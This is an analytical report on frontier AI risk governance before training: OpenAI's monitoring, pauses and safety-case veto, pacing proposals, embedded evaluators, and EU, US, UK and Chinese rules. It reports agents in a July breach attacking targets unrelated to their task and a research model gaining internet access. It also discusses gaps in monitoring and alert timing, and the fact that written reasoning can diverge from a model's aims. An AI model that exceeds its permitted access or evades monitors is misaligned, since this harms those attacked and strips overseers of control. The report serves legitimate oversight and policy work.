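These scores have limits. Siméon Campos co-wrote the earlier framework that the criteria build on and also worked on the scoring, so a different team might have weighted things differently. The researchers scored what companies had written, and a company can do more or less than it promises. It is also harsh to hold a young industry to standards that aviation took decades to develop, though this objection applies less to the 54% total, which counts only practices that at least one company already had in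 writing.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a broader rating that also covers companies' conduct, had similar results. Its highest overall grade in 2025 was a C+, for Anthropic.

### Predictions that outsiders can check

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 are still the best-known case of a developer comparing predictions with a frontier model's results. They covered the model's prediction error and its performance on short programming exercises. Public forecasts of dangerous capabilities are much harder to find.

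The closest recent example is a planning assumption by OpenAI. *OpenAI*, a December 2025 news brief for Bloomberg Government (Coulton, 2025), reported that the company was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk and was strengthening them for defensive cybersecurity work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above "high".

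OpenAI's assumption was sensible, and events justified its concern. But the assumption may have been one level too low, which matters because "Critical" is the level at which OpenAI requires the full set of safeguards during development. Nobody can score the assumption as a forecast either, because OpenAI gave no probability or date. If OpenAI had estimated, say, a 20% chance of a "Critical" model by the end of 2026, it would have had a reason to start on the stronger safeguards immediately, and outsiders could later have judged its forecasting.

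OpenAI lacked some of those safeguards at the time of the breach in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on staff use and on frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools. With a list of all the systems the models could reach, like the one described earlier for loss of control, OpenAI could have found that gap before the breach.

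### Two pauses at OpenAI

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working on research tasks in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the tasks one at a time to decide which could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was part of the same effort. By 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training runs and tests still had to be moved to more secure systems.

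OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Its new monitoring system also needs about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Under the new rules, the system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and otherwise should pause the activity. An agent that runs 20 commands a minute could therefore run 1,200 in the hour before staff pause it.

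The monitoring also relies partly on models' written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect what a model is trying to do, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew about this problem and had designed its training to reduce it.

OpenAI had another incident about a month after announcing these measures. A research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains frontier models without an internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a separate system can halt models' output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much faster than before,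 but it doesn't include the time before someone gives the order.

Both pauses followed failures, and some OpenAI staff objected to this reactive approach. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that Robinson, a safety employee who left in October, criticised the company's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge.

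OpenAI held back its largest planned run and made the start of training depend on evidence from smaller runs. This is closer to the purpose of a pre-training assessment, though OpenAI made this decision after the breach too.

### A safety case, a dissent and a veto

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, in the middle of the second pause. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure:

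1. The team prepares a safety case before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run. It covers the training itself, the sandbox and the monitoring.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
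4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every run that depends on it.

The individual veto is a big change from a system in which leaders can simply reject the safety group's advice. Suppose three reviewers judge a run independently, and each has a 40% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If any one of them can stop the run, there is a 78% chance that a flawed run is stopped, compared with 35% if two must agree. The veto also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer would wrongly block a sound run 10% of the time, the veto would block 27% of sound runs, compared with 3% under a majority vote. The veto still seems worthwhile, since a delayed run costs money and a dangerous one could do permanent harm.

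However, the 78% depends on the reviewers being independent. Two of the three lead research, and all three work for the same company and will read the same safety case. If they always made the same mistakes, three vetoes would be no better than one. OpenAI tries to change the incentives by holding a run's leaders accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. Giving an outside reviewer a veto would do more to make the reviews independent.

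The guidelines also do not cover pre-training, so the developer of the example model could use all 10^27 FLOP before it had to write a safety case. OpenAI was still implementing even these guidelines when it published them.

A written dissent is useful only if employees feel free to disagree. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three reply that they acted within the company's norms at the time, and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the rules, but the fear would be a problem either way, because employees who worry about losing their jobs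 are likely to write weak dissents.

### The case for slowing down together

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Within a month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the July breach, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He fears that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

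By "pacing" he means taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outsiders confirming that the company has done so. He doesn't want companies to stop training. He proposes placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating among democratic countries, and then seeking agreements with authoritarian ones. In 2023, he thinks, a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks an extra year or two would now be very valuable because researchers could study models that deceive and cheat.

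Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a fair reason to be suspicious, since a limit on the pace of development could preserve the leader's advantage even if it applied equally to everyone. But Karpf's argument is about who should set the limit, and it does little to rebut Amodei's reasons for slowing down.

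Amodei has since asked for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He still rejects a complete pause because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

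OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, the same day Amodei's second essay appeared. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call for shared limits on how far AI can surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

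The two companies also differ on how to measure progress. OpenAI favours perplexity, while Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do. Perplexity is easier to forecast before training but misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so each measure suits a different stage. Regulators could use a forecast of low perplexity to decide which planned runs need a full assessment, then use capability tests to decide whether the safeguards are adequate. The companies may not be far apart on this, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests.

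### Would a company in a race stop itself?

The usual objection to pre-training risk assessment is that a developer racing its rivals won't let its own assessment stop a training run. A simple example shows how this could happen.

Suppose two developers each have a risky training run planned. Pausing for a month would cost each developer $10 million but save it $30 million in expected losses from accidents and lawsuits. If only one paused, it would also lose $100 million of business to the other. The table shows the first developer's gain or loss, compared with neither pausing.

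| | The rival pauses | The rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pauses | Gains $20 million | Loses $80 million |
| The developer carries on | Gains $100 million | No change |

The developer and its rival would both be better off if both paused. But whatever the rival does, the developer makes $80 million more by carrying on. The table leaves out the harm to everyone else because the developer doesn't pay for it.

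When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made a similar point, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival reflects the same pressure.

The charge is too strong if it means that no developer will ever stop, because OpenAI has paused alone twice. According to Constantin, OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It may have expected another breach to do it more harm than the lost business. Its employees may also have influenced it, as 394 of them had signed a petition for pacing.

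The charge still holds in a weaker form. Each of OpenAI's two pauses lasted two weeks or less, and the company could expect to release its models afterwards. Neither pause shows that a company would make a much larger sacrifice because of an assessment, such as cancelling a model or waiting a year for a safer data centre.

Common rules could remove most of the penalty for pausing. In the example, though, an agreement alone wouldn't be enough, because each developer would still gain $80 million by secretly breaking it. To deter this, a fine would have to be more than $80 million if inspectors always caught the cheat, and more than $160 million if they caught it half the time. The details missing from OpenAI's proposal are therefore important, because without somebody to check compliance and impose a penalty, even companies that sincerely want to slow down would have reason to distrust each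 other.

### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors are independent evaluators who work inside an AI company with access similar to that of its employees. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any agreement on pace, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In September, Anthropic committed to hosting them, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Amodei says the accord advocated similar steps.

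A familiar argument for embedded evaluators is that tests just before release come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do this kind of work, but the history of OpenAI's monitoring supports it.

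In the GovAI paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies start embedded assessments now. At a minimum, assessors should examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. Assessors should work continuously, have the same access as employees who do similar work, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They should also agree with the company in advance on how to escalate a serious finding.

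AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, sets out further conditions. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. Each company should also host several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree.

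OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Even with full access, assessors might not examine a run before it starts. GovAI's minimum list doesn't include a developer's forecasts or its decision to train, and a quarterly report could come far too late. If the example model's run took 100 days and began just after one report, the next would appear around day 90. The developer should therefore show the assessors its forecasts, taxonomy and stopping conditions before the run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. For a claim such as "this model will not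 succeed on more than half of our break-in tasks", they could check the evidence before training and the results at each checkpoint. They should also be able to take an objection straight to the board while the company can still change the model's size and data.

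## What do laws and public commitments require before training?

No country seems to require a developer to get permission before it trains a frontier model. The EU comes closest. A developer has to tell the European Commission about a large planned training run and, if it follows the EU's Code of Practice, estimate when its models will become more dangerous. Most other duties apply to the company as a whole or begin when it releases a model. Many companies have promised to do more than the law requires, but they can decide when their promises apply.

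### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to develop a model further only if they judged that the remaining risks would stay below thresholds they had set in advance and, in the extreme case, not to develop it at all.

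The words "as appropriate" greatly weaken the promise, because a company can decide that an assessment before training isn't appropriate and still comply. The commitments are also voluntary and include no penalty for breaking them.

The companies agreed to be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless publishing the details would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to an extent that the public benefit doesn't justify. In those cases they should give the details to "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers what this could mean before a training run starts, listing eight kinds of information that a company could share and three main reasons for sharing them.

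One benefit of telling governments about a model before training is that it gives them and others time to prepare. Governments used to learn about a powerful new model from the company's blog post. With a few months' notice, outside testers could keep staff available, cybersecurity agencies could help protect the training run from spies, and schools and job centres could plan for the release.

Officials could also check the developer's figures against each other. The example model needs 10^27 FLOP. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a 100-day run needs about 116,000 chips. If the developer reports 300,000 chips dedicated to the run, those chips could perform 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, and officials should ask why the stated figure is so much lower.

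The third reason is accountability. If a company says before training that outside testers will have eight weeks with the model and then gives them two, everyone can see that it changed its plan.

Belfield doesn't settle who should see which information. For five of the eight items, he concludes only that someone must weigh the commercial costs against the public benefits. The developer of the example model might divide the information like this.

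| Information | What the public sees | What only the government sees |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The season when training should end | Exact start and end dates |
| Compute | More than 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Training data | It includes extra biology | Which kinds of biology papers, and how the filter works |
| Expected capability | Which risk thresholds the model might approach | The forecast ranges and the evidence for them |
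| Monitoring during the run | Tests each time compute doubles | The tests themselves |
| Computing cluster | The owner and the main energy source | The exact site and its total computing power |
| Security | Whether it meets the company's own commitments | The RAND security level and the specific protections |
| Testers | Who they are and how long they will have | Their contracts and access rights |

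### Secrecy, security and paperwork

Companies have good commercial reasons not to disclose details of a planned training run. A rival that knew the end date and the amount of compute could estimate the new model's cost, strength and release date, then rush out a competing model. Details of the training data could also help copyright holders sue. But this secrecy protects the company more than it protects the public, so these reasons seem weak grounds for keeping the same details from a government.

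The security objection is stronger, because an attacker would want to know which data centre holds the weights and which protections are missing. Belfield would therefore give the details only to trusted actors, though he notes that satellite images already show the largest sites and their power supplies. However, a government office that holds every company's security plans would be a prime target for spies. It should collect only what it will use, and protect that information as well as the companies do.

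Belfield thinks the paperwork would be a small burden because companies will already have all this information. They will have the dates, compute and location, but they will have capability forecasts only if they make them, and they have published little evidence that they do. Having to share a forecast would be a real but useful burden for a company that hasn't made one.

### When the EU must hear about a run

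The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

The second half of that rule moves the deadline to before training in most cases. Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that companies can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold, because they allocate compute in advance. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate the total compute before they start a large run and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold.

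Suppose the example model's developer commits the compute on 1 March, starts training on 1 April at 10^25 FLOP a day, and wants to sell the model in the EU from 1 December. The run would pass the threshold at the end of its first day, but the developer would know on 1 March that it will.

| Date | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 15 March | Notify the Commission by this date |
| 1 April | Start assessing risks continuously, as training begins |
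| 12 April | Under the Code, have its safety framework confirmed by this date, if it notified on 15 March and has no framework yet |
| April to November | Under the Code, run lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen |
| Before 1 December | Under the Code, finish the full assessment and send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office |

The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, but it doesn't need to list the model's risks. A developer that wants to avoid the extra duties can argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but the Commission can reject that argument.

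Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the lighter tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full standards. The developer chooses when to run them, for instance after using a certain amount of compute or when more staff get access. If the results are bad, the developer may have to do the full assessment early. Otherwise, it has to do so only before putting the model on the market.

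The EU can know about a training run before it starts even if no one has assessed the planned model's risks. Under the Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run." A developer new to the Code could wait until 12 April to confirm its framework. By then the run would have used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the predecessor's entire training.

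The Code has a rule that could stop a training run. Signatories may proceed with development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, they must fix the problem before proceeding, so training despite such a forecast would break the Code.

Only some of these requirements are legally binding. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and companies can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did. The Act's duties are also much clearer at release than during training. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, while Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development.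 A company could therefore cite the exemption to contest a duty during training.

### Estimating when a model will reach the next risk tier

Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the Code comes closest of any of these rules to requiring forecasts of dangerous capabilities. Signatories divide each of the main systemic risks into tiers based on what a model can do. In their frameworks, they must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

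The example model's developer might define a cyber tier that starts at 50% success on its break-in test. It could write in its framework that the example model has a 9% chance of exceeding that level, and that one of the developer's models has a 50% chance of doing so within two years, assuming that agent tools improve at their recent pace. The AI Office would get the unredacted framework within five working days of its confirmation, so officials could later compare these estimates with what happened.

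When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also include a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer that expected a capability two years later than it arrived should therefore leave a wider margin in its next assessment.

The AI Office may learn something about the example model from the report on its predecessor. A model's report has to outline how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ in capabilities and propensities.

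These duties still don't require a developer to assess a specific model before training it. The timeline covers all of a company's models together, so a developer could satisfy the measure without mentioning the training run it is about to start. Each company also defines its own tiers, so it can set the next one high enough to report truthfully that it doesn't expect to reach it for years.

Signatories may base their estimates partly on forecasts they produce with other developers. Joint forecasts could reveal a risk that is not apparent from any single company's estimate. If five developers each have a 10% chance of reaching a dangerous tier within a year, and their chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. Their chances are probably linked because they use similar methods, so the true figure would be between 10% and 41%.

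The signatories could work on this in their taskforce. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026 and discussed how information about models' real-world use could support risk assessments. Under the Code, signatories also commit to using their best efforts to collect such information for their timelines. Companies might worry that pooling forecasts directly would raise competition law problems. Belfield suggests sharing sensitive information through a third party or a government. The AI Office could do this by collecting the estimates and publishing only the combined result.

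### The American rules that disappeared

The United States briefly had a stronger reporting duty than the EU has now. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require companies to report ongoing or planned training of models using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to describe how they protected the training process and the weights.

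In September 2024 the department proposed a detailed rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on any such run they planned for the next six months. The department wanted security details because hostile actors might disable or manipulate models that the government relied on. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

California nearly went further with SB 1047. The first version of the bill, from February 2024, would have made developers decide before training whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities in the planned model. Legislators later dropped this requirement, which may have been wise given how hard such capabilities are to predict. The version they passed, which did not become law, would instead have required developers to have cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely, and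 a written safety protocol before starting to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone would use a model in a risky setting. Neither objection is a good argument against having a shutdown procedure ready, but the first is a real problem with compute thresholds.

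### State laws now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. It treats a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a model for which it "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. The law therefore covers the company from the first day of the run, before the total passes the threshold. But the company doesn't have to file anything about the run before it starts. It must publish a report on the model at or before release.

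SB 53 also requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, secure unreleased weights and manage the dangers of using models internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. The law doesn't require them to do any of this work before training, though a careful company would do some of it by then.

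New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue figure. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). The state has opened registration for these companies. Registration identifies developers to officials but does not notify them of particular training runs.

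Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company had assessed its last training run before starting it. But because the audits are annual and not timed to training runs, a 100-day run could easily end before the next audit.

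### Federal proposals and the White House

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
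- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act could affect training the most. Its limit on the growth of capabilities might require a company to change a run before it starts, and evaluators inside the company could see the plans for the run. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and at the current pace a developer could train several generations of models in that time.

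The FRONTIER Act has changed a lot since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which would have set national standards to avoid differing state rules. Duties such as audits and catastrophic risk assessments would have depended on the developer's size.

The White House relies mostly on agreements, such as its voluntary accord with six companies, and on its own deadlines. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. Their claim suggests that companies already need informal approval to release models. An outside auditor could check a developer's forecasts before its next training run, but only if the audit covers plans as well as finished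 models.

### Britain and China

Britain has made the clearest official statement that managing risk can't wait until a model's release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) says that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself." The institute wants to help the industry develop better technical practices, which could later become formal standards, but it is not trying to impose requirements and has no power to do so.

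In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that Britain has no legal framework for frontier AI and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee the institute access to models before release. The committee lists ten gaps, including weak control over training, containment and internal use. It also notes that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British law on training would therefore cover few frontier training runs, but a law on release could apply to any company that wants British customers. The committee is asking for evidence on a global safety convention, which Britain could promote when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

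China's rules address preparation for training, but mainly to control content. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require developers to use lawful sources of training data. A national standard adds that before collecting data from a source, a developer should check a sample and exclude the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful content. A filter for dangerous biology papers could work the same way, though a 5% limit would be far too lenient for hazardous instructions.

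The most important check under China's Interim Measures is a security assessment and filing with the authorities, which a company must complete before it offers certain services to the public. The Measures don't apply to a company that develops a model but doesn't offer it to people in China, so a developer could train a very capable model and use it internally without being subject to them.

### Compute, capability or revenue?

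A law has to define which companies or models it covers, and a duty to act before training only works if the developer can tell in advance that it applies.

| Trigger | Example | Can the developer know before the run? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10^25 FLOP in the EU, 10^26 in California | Yes, from its plan | Better methods make smaller runs just as dangerous |
| Capability | Reaching a risk tier in the Code | Only as a forecast | A company can argue for a low forecast |
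| Revenue | More than $500 million a year in California and New York | Yes, from last year's accounts | It measures the company, not the model |

Compute is the only one of the three that describes the planned model and that a developer can know with confidence in advance. But a fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, then in two years a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP will produce a model as strong as today's 10^26 FLOP model, yet fall below a threshold of 10^26. AISI used compute as a rough guide to which models it should test, and acknowledged in 2024 that the method was imperfect. Regulators can lower the threshold, but it will then also cover harmless models.

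Capability is much closer to what people fear, but before a run, a legal duty based on capability would have to depend on a probability, such as a 10% chance of reaching 50% on the break-in test. The example model's chance is 9%, and a slightly steeper curve would have put it above 10%. A company that wanted to avoid the duty could choose the flatter curve, and a regulator would struggle to prove the choice was dishonest.

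A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to decide how much a company must report, because it spares small firms paperwork they can't afford. But it is a bad way to decide whether a company's model is dangerous. A start-up with billions from investors and no revenue could train the example model and avoid all the duties reserved for large developers.

These weaknesses suggest using planned compute to decide who must give notice, and then capability forecasts to decide how closely officials examine the planned run. The compute threshold can be fairly low if the notice is only a page long. The case for considering more than compute is much stronger for a duty that could delay a run.

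### Should training need approval?

Even the bolder current proposals would mostly have the government decide at release rather than before training. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also calls on legislators to create, in advance, a power to apply stronger measures if they become necessary, up to restricting access to computing power.

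The best arguments for requiring approval to train are that a licence to release a model comes too late to prevent theft or internal misuse, and that a regulator could hold competing companies to the same standard. The system wouldn't need many staff, because few companies can afford frontier training runs. Nuclear regulation is a precedent, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally issued one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it, so safety review starts before construction.

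Enforcement also looks possible. Microsoft proposes that providers of computing power identify customers who buy or otherwise obtain enough for frontier work, and who ultimately controls those customers. Officials could compare the providers' records with the notices they received and look into any large training run that nobody declared.

The strongest objection to requiring approval before training is that officials would be judging a model that doesn't exist yet, using forecasts that are weakest for the most serious dangers. Suppose companies propose 100 training runs, two of which would produce a dangerous model. If officials recognise a dangerous plan 60% of the time and wrongly reject a safe one 10% of the time, they will on average stop 1.2 dangerous runs and 9.8 safe ones. Those safe runs might have led to new medicines or better defences against hackers. Approval could also make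 the remaining 0.8 dangerous runs riskier if the company treats its licence as proof of safety.

Requiring a licence to train a model also creates political dangers. A government that can forbid training can favour companies it likes, and large companies can afford the lawyers and paperwork more easily than new ones. One country's licensing law doesn't cover training runs in another. Developers now train the same model several times, so the law would also have to specify which runs need a licence.

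Defenders of approval can partly answer this objection. A rejected company can improve its security or change its data and apply again, so most of the 9.8 safe runs would be delayed rather than cancelled. Delay is much less harmful than cancellation, though it is still a serious loss in a fast-moving field.

On present evidence, a full licence based on predicted capability seems hard to justify, because officials would so often be wrong. A short waiting period, like the one American drug companies already work under, is easier to defend. Before first testing a new drug on people, they send their plans to the Food and Drug Administration and can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. For a training run, officials could object on grounds they can check in advance, such as weak protection for the weights, no tested way to halt the run, or no forecast at all. If the example model's developer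 filed its plans on 1 March, the day it committed the compute, the 30 days would end on 31 March and training could begin on 1 April as planned.
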